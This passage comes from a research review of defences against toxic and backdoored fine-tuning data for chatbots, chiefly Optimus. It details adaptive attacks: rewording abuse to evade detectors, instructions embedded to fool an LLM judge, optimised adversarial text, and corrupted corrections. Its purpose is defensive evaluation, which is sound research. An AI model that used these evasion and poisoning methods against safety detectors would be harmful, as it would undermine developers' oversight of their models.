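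Surgery adds a penalty to the fine-tuning loss. It concerns attention heads, the parts of a language model that control how much each token draws on the others. Many heads give a great deal of attention to a single token, often the first one, which researchers call an attention sink. Liu and colleagues measured the strength of each head's sink on harmful answers and on refusals, and penalised heads with a stronger sink on the harmful answers:

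penalty = λ × average over all heads of max(0, sink on harmful answers − sink on refusals).

Their Llama-3-8B model gave harmful answers to 8.4% of malicious requests on average, compared with 23.1% after ordinary fine-tuning, and its accuracy in mathematics rose from 65.6% to 68.7%. The explanation is less certain than the result, because according to a heading in the paper, disabling heads with a stronger sink on harmful answers makes the model safer, but the text below it reports the opposite.

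Hardening did poorly in some competitors' tests. In Nguyen and colleagues' four tasks, models hardened with Vaccine gave harmful answers 40.9% of the time, more often than the undefended models. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports attacks that retrained all the weights of hardened models on harmful data. Across nine combinations of attack data and test prompts, Vaccine never beat ordinary safety training, and Booster beat it in three, by about three percentage points at most. These attacks are harsher than the one in *Optimus*, where the developer runs the training and can choose a low-rank adapter.

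Cheruvu and colleagues left Vaccine and Booster out of their comparison partly because they regard both as defences against an attacker who controls the whole training process. But Akram and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues both assume, like *Optimus*, that the attacker supplies only the data, so it would be reasonable to test hardened models on toxic conversations. Optimus could also use a hardened model as its base model, since the two defences act at different times.

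### Repairing the finished chatbot

A developer can also try to restore safety after fine-tuning. Nguyen and colleagues note that this gives the developer more control, because the other defences may work only with certain training settings. Safe LoRA, for example, adjusts the trained adapter using the difference between a safety-aligned model and its unaligned version. Antidote removes weights associated with harmful answers.

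In the StarDSS researchers' test with entirely harmful data, Safe LoRA raised the share of safe responses on AdvBench only from 3.3% to 3.9%. With mostly harmless data and some trusted safety examples, 97.1% of responses were safe. Most of that success probably came from the safety examples, since adding them to ordinary fine-tuning gave 89.5%.

Antidote uses reference examples to find the harmful weights, which it then removes. Cheruvu and colleagues object that it works badly if those examples don't cover the toxicity the chatbot has learned, and that removing weights reduces conversational quality, but they did not test Antidote. The first objection matters most for a developer who doesn't know what the dataset contains, because reference examples of dangerous requests may not help find the weights that make a chatbot agree with insults.

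### What each method needs

Many small developers could not use all of these methods. Some fine-tune through a commercial service that lets them change the data and prompts but not the loss or the model's internal states. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that hardening requires full access to the model, and that poorly chosen settings can make it fail or destabilise training. However, the extra cost of hardening arises only once, so a company that fine-tunes the same model for many customers can spread it over all of them.

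In the table, "labels" means toxic or non-toxic labels for the developer's own dataset, and "reference data" means examples from elsewhere.

| Method | Labels | Access to the model | Detector | Reference data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control tokens | Yes, from people or a detector | Ordinary fine-tuning | Only if people have not labelled the data | None |
| Cringe loss | Yes, from people or a detector | Control of the loss | Yes, to label new replies in repeated rounds | None |
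| StarDSS | None | Control of the loss, and a frozen copy of the model | A guard model that can score unfinished replies | Optional safety examples |
| Persona vectors | None | Internal states | None for the screening itself | Prompts that bring out and suppress a named trait |
| Inoculation prompting | None if every example gets the prompt | Ordinary fine-tuning | Only to restrict the prompt to flagged examples | None, but the developer must name the behaviour |
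| VaccineBooster | None | Weights and internal states, before fine-tuning | None | Harmful answers and refusals |
| Antibody | None | Weights before fine-tuning, and control of the loss | None (uses the model's own tendency to refuse) | Harmful answers and refusals |
| Surgery | None | Attention values, and control of the loss | None | Harmful answers and refusals |
| Safe LoRA | None | The trained adapter, and aligned and unaligned versions of the model | None | None |
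| Optimus, for comparison | None | Weights, for fine-tuning and DPO | Yes | None, but contextual correction needs a model to write replies |

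## Attackers who know the defence

An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. Against Optimus, an attacker can try to hide toxic examples from the detector or corrupt the replies that replace them. The attacker may know only that a defence exists, may also know the detector's prompts, or may have a copy of the detecting model to practise on.

*AlcaTRAz* (2026), a paper on defending chatbots against jailbreaks, similarly distinguishes between attackers who are unaware of a defence, those who know its general type and those who know its exact rule. It tests only unaware attackers and claims no protection against those who know the rule.

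### Why unaware attackers prove little

A filter can look almost perfect until attackers adapt to it. Weeks and colleagues tested several defences in simulations of dialogue-based learning, first against fake users who wrote ordinary abuse. In the adaptive version, the fake users reworded the abuse until a publicly available toxicity classifier no longer flagged it. They had no access to the developer's own classifier.

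The table shows the response toxicity rate (RTR) of DD-BART when 30% of conversations are attacked. The multi-level filter removes toxic examples before training. When the chatbot is in use, the filter also checks 20 possible replies to each message and discards any that it labels toxic.

| Defence | Toxic contexts, unaware | Toxic contexts, adaptive | Messages with trigger, unaware | Messages with trigger, adaptive |
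|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.5% | 56.8% | 89.6% | 61.6% |
| Filter before training | 5.9% | 36.7% | 0.02% | 46.6% |
| Perspective before training | 10.9% | 31.0% | 0.7% | 38.7% |
| Multi-level filter | 5.4% | 18.2% | 0% | 13.4% |
| Control tokens | 6.6% | 33.5% | 0% | 47.5% |

Every defence nearly eliminated the backdoor when attackers were unaware of it. When attackers adapted to the defence, the chatbot still gave toxic replies to more than a third of triggered messages under three of the four defences. But rewording the abuse also made the undefended chatbot learn the backdoor less well.

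An adaptive attack can also fail because it is badly made. The same approach achieved little against BlenderBot, where a filter applied before training kept the backdoor's RTR to 2.8%. Only 16.5% of the reworded messages got past the developer's classifier, and Weeks and colleagues expected better rewording to strengthen the attack. A low RTR after an adaptive attack is therefore good evidence for a defence only if the attack substantially weakened the component it targeted.

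The problem is common in research on language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a model reads). They adapted their attacks to each defence and worked without a tight limit on computing. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, although attacks had success rates near zero in most of the original evaluations.

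Those attackers could try one prompt after another on a finished model and see how it responded. Someone who contaminates a dataset usually can't refine an attack this way, because they may get only one attempt and never learn which examples the detector flagged. The success rates therefore don't apply to Optimus, but the criticism of tests with fixed attacks still does.

### Rewording the toxic examples

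Cheruvu and colleagues ran four attacks on the LLaMA-2 chatbot's defence. The table compares the results with Optimus's performance on ordinary toxic data. All the tests used the refusal classifier as the detector.

| Attack | Category and correction | Change in detector's recall (percentage points) | RTR, attack without defence | RTR, attack with Optimus | RTR, ordinary toxic data with Optimus | Clean baseline |
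|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Offensive, canned | −2.9 | 47.7% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 8.8% |
| Rewording | Offensive, contextual | −2.9 | 47.7% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 8.8% |
| Rewording | Specialised, canned | −1.6 | 59.8% | 1.8% | 3.0% | 13.1% |
| Rewording | Specialised, contextual | −1.6 | 59.8% | 3.0% | 3.2% | 13.1% |
| Simple embedded instruction | Specialised, contextual | +3.2 | 58.3% | 4.5% | 3.2% | 13.1% |
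| Optimised text | Specialised, contextual | −52.2 | 47.3% | 7.9% | 3.2% | 13.1% |
| Attack on the corrected replies | Specialised, contextual | Not reported | 50.1% | 17.3% | 3.2% | 13.1% |

In the rewording attack, a language model rewrote toxic replies so that they kept their meaning but looked safe to a detector. The attacker knew the detector's prompts but not which model the developer used, and could not test examples on the detector.

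The final RTR was very low, but the attack had reduced the detector's recall by less than three points, so the rest of the defence faced almost the same task as with ordinary toxic data. The low RTR is therefore better evidence that the attack was weak than that Optimus is strong.

The attack was weak even though the attacker seems to have been lucky in the specialised category, where the researchers checked the rewritten replies against LLaMA-2-Chat 7B, the same model they had chosen as the detector. A likely reason is that they accepted only rewrites that stayed very close to the original in wording or meaning. If no rewrite qualified, they left the original toxic reply in the data. They do not report how often this happened, so many of the "adversarial" examples may have been unaltered toxic replies.

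### Text aimed at the detector

An attacker can also insert text addressed to the detector into a toxic example. In the simplest version, this text instructs the detector to answer that the conversation is safe.

The instruction backfired, and the detector found slightly more of the toxic examples than before. Cheruvu and colleagues credit their prompt, which puts the developer's question after the example so that the model reads the genuine instruction last. Without this layout, recall would have fallen by 38 points.

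Nasr and colleagues give a reason not to rely on this. One of the defences they broke, Prompt Sandwiching, works in much the same way, by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. In a test with AI assistants that use software tools, known attacks succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time, while attacks found by automated search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Participants in an online competition found another 178 successful attacks. The rates could differ for a detector, because making it output "yes" is different from making an assistant take an action. But Cheruvu and colleagues tried only one ready-made instruction, and its failure doesn't show that a better one would fail.

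The next attack was much stronger. The attacker had full access to the detector and used automated optimisation to find text that made it label toxic examples as safe. An attacker could realistically have this access when someone uses Optimus as published, because the prompts are in the paper and LLaMA-2-Chat is free to download.

The detector's recall fell from about 83% to 31%. At that rate, it would miss about 1,520 of the 2,200 toxic examples in the specialised training set, compared with 370 normally. The chatbot's RTR rose from 3.2% to 7.9% but stayed well below the clean baseline of 13.1%. This is the best evidence that Optimus can withstand an adaptive attack, because the defence still met its goal even though the attack clearly weakened the detector.

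The result is hard to reconcile with the recall stress test, in which the RTR reached 46% with only about 1,000 missed examples. Most of the examples missed in that test were replies that agree with toxic remarks, whereas the optimised text probably hid some examples of every class and left several hundred corrected examples across all three. If so, an attacker who focused on hiding one class could do far more damage with the same loss of recall.

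The added text may also have made the toxic examples less effective. It appears to have been part of the reply, so some of the chatbot's training would have gone into learning to produce it. With no defence, the RTR was 47.3% in this attack and 59.6% for the same category without the added text.

The attack would also be easy to detect. The researchers optimised one piece of text for use on all the examples, and it looked like gibberish. A developer could find it in minutes by searching for repeated strings, then delete every example that contained it. To avoid this, an attacker would have to vary the text, which takes more computing, or make it read like normal language.

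### Corrupting the corrected replies

Contextual correction gives an attacker a second target, the language model that reads the untrusted context and writes the new reply. Cheruvu and colleagues assumed an attacker with full knowledge of this model and added text to the contexts designed to make it write something toxic.

The attack worked on 10.5% of the targeted contexts. With these examples in the data, Optimus reduced the RTR from 50.1% to 17.3%, which Cheruvu and colleagues describe as close to the clean baseline of 13.1%. Despite this large reduction, the defence failed by the researchers' own standard. The RTR was still about a third above the baseline and more than five times the RTR that Optimus reached on ordinary toxic data.

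Relatively few bad corrections caused this. If the detector flagged toxic examples at its usual rate, about 190 of the replacement replies would have been toxic. The optimised attack on the detector let through more than 1,500 toxic examples but did less harm. Toxic corrections probably do more harm because training uses them twice. The chatbot first learns to imitate them during fine-tuning, and DPO then treats them as the preferred replies, which pushes the chatbot towards toxicity in those contexts.

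Canned correction avoids the problem because the developer writes a single replacement sentence, and no model reads the attacker's text to produce it. This is an advantage over contextual correction if the developer expects a capable attacker, but the canned reply is a poor answer to someone in distress.

A developer who wants contextual replies could check each one with the refusal classifier before using it, and replace any that fail with the canned sentence. At its usual speed, the classifier could check the 2,400 or so corrections in under three minutes. Showing it only the corrected reply would keep the attacker's text out of the check, but it would then miss replies that are toxic only in context. Cheruvu and colleagues suggest a related measure, screening the dataset for jailbreak attempts before applying Optimus, but they tested neither this nor the check on corrected replies.

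### Fake users and a retrained chatbot

Cheruvu and colleagues also tested Optimus against the adaptive version of Weeks and colleagues' dialogue-based learning attacks, in which the abuse is reworded. They reproduced the attacks on DD-BART with the original code and data and averaged the results over five training runs. The table shows the RTR for each kind of attack.

| Defence | Backdoor: messages with trigger | Backdoor: polite messages without trigger | Indiscriminate: toxic contexts | Indiscriminate: polite contexts |
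|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.2% | 1.2% | 54.8% | 13.8% |
| Multi-level filter | 15.6% | 0.2% | 18.1% | 1.7% |
| Optimus, contextual correction | 0.04% | 0.02% | 0.6% | 0.02% |

Optimus almost eliminated both kinds of toxicity. Correction seems well suited to backdoors. Weeks and colleagues found that a filter can break the link between the trigger and abuse by removing enough of the toxic examples. Optimus goes further by keeping the trigger in each corrected example and pairing it with a decent reply, which teaches the model the opposite of what the attacker wanted.

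The comparison with the multi-level filter is unfair because the attack was adapted to the filter but hardly at all to Optimus. The fake users had practised on an older kind of toxicity classifier, similar to the one inside the filter, whereas Optimus uses a much larger language model as its detector. Cheruvu and colleagues cite researchers who argue that attacks designed for older text classifiers work poorly on language models. They don't report how many of the reworded examples the refusal classifier caught, which would show how difficult the test was.

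DD-BART is also a small chatbot, built on a model from 2020. BART was much easier to protect than LLaMA-2 in the main Optimus experiments, so a near-perfect result on DD-BART is weak evidence about larger models.

The experiment covered only one round of retraining. In real use, an attacker could talk to the updated chatbot, see which kinds of abuse it had picked up and write more of those before the next round. This feedback would give the attacker some advantage over one with only a single attempt.

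### The limits of reading the text

Every stage of Optimus depends on the detector, and attackers have long been able to exploit detectors. *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor* (2023) showed that small changes to individual words made toxicity classifiers miss toxic text, with a success rate above 98% against classifiers that assign several labels at once. Training the classifiers on altered examples helped, but developers can train only on alterations that somebody has already thought of.

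An attacker can also try to evade a filter without disguising any words, by choosing a kind of abuse the filter wasn't trained on. When Weeks and colleagues trained a filter only on insults, its recall on the attack against DD-BART was 70%, compared with 97% for a filter trained on a wider range of toxic comments. For BlenderBot, the figures were 60% and 96%. The refusal classifier has no such training set, but it depends on what LLaMA-2-Chat's developers taught the model to avoid, and an attacker can look for gaps in what they covered.

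Language models are also vulnerable because they follow instructions, including ones in the text they are supposed to judge. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025), which studies attacks on models used as judges, describes an attacker who knows the system prompt and filtering rules as a stronger threat than those it tested, especially if the defence stays the same for a long time. A developer can make it harder for attackers to practise against the detector by changing its model and prompt wording, and by keeping both private. This only delays an attacker who has time to try several likely models.

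Training data can pass on a harmful trait even when every example in it looks harmless. A defence that begins with a text detector would then have nothing to flag or correct.

### What a convincing test would include

Cheruvu and colleagues deserve credit for testing attacks with full access to the models, which many papers on defences leave out. But they used existing methods and aimed each attack at one stage of the defence. They did not optimise any attack to make the finished chatbot toxic after detection, correction and DPO had all been applied. The models they attacked date from 2020 to 2023.

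A convincing test would let the attacker combine any methods to raise the finished chatbot's RTR. For example, the attacker might hide one class of toxicity from the detector while corrupting the corrections for another. The test should use current models for the chatbot, the detector and the correcting model, because newer models may recognise more toxicity but may also follow hidden instructions more readily.

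Attacks on the whole of Optimus are hard to test because each attempt requires a full training run, whereas a jailbreak can be tested in seconds. At the 4.1 hours per run that Cheruvu and colleagues measured, 100 attempts would take about 17 days on two data-centre graphics cards and cost roughly 1,650 dollars at two dollars per card per hour. Researchers could search for attacks on a smaller chatbot first and run only the best ones in full. The training runs also slow real attackers, but not by much. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence isn't secure if a day on a cluster of ordinary graphics cards can defeat it.

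The test should also cover attackers with different amounts of knowledge. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) gives a small example from prompt-injection research. Its attacker is a different model from both its target and the model that judges the results. The paper tests the attacker at several levels of knowledge, from full access to seeing only the system's answers, and reports its best result. This is sound practice, because an average over many weak attacks would hide one that works. However, with 30 scenarios and a limited number of attempts, the test could easily miss a successful attack.

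Nasr and colleagues recommend including human attackers, who often find methods that automated searches miss. They also checked every successful attack by hand to make sure it had not merely exploited a flaw in the scoring. Overlooking a successful attack matters just as much here, because a chatbot that learns reworded abuse may produce replies the evaluator doesn't recognise as toxic. Weeks and colleagues retrained their evaluator on reworded examples for this reason, and researchers testing Optimus should do the same.

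Researchers who test a defence against such attackers should report the final RTR and the results of each stage: how far recall fell in each class, how many corrections were toxic, and how toxic the chatbot was in each class afterwards. Running the same attack on a simpler defence, such as deletion, would show whether the attack was strong enough to be a fair test.

Some attackers may want to ruin the chatbot's conversation rather than make it abusive. They could try to get harmless examples flagged, so that the defence replaces good replies with evasive ones. In the Optimus tests with the defence in place, perplexity under attack stayed close to its usual level, but none of those attacks was designed to raise it.
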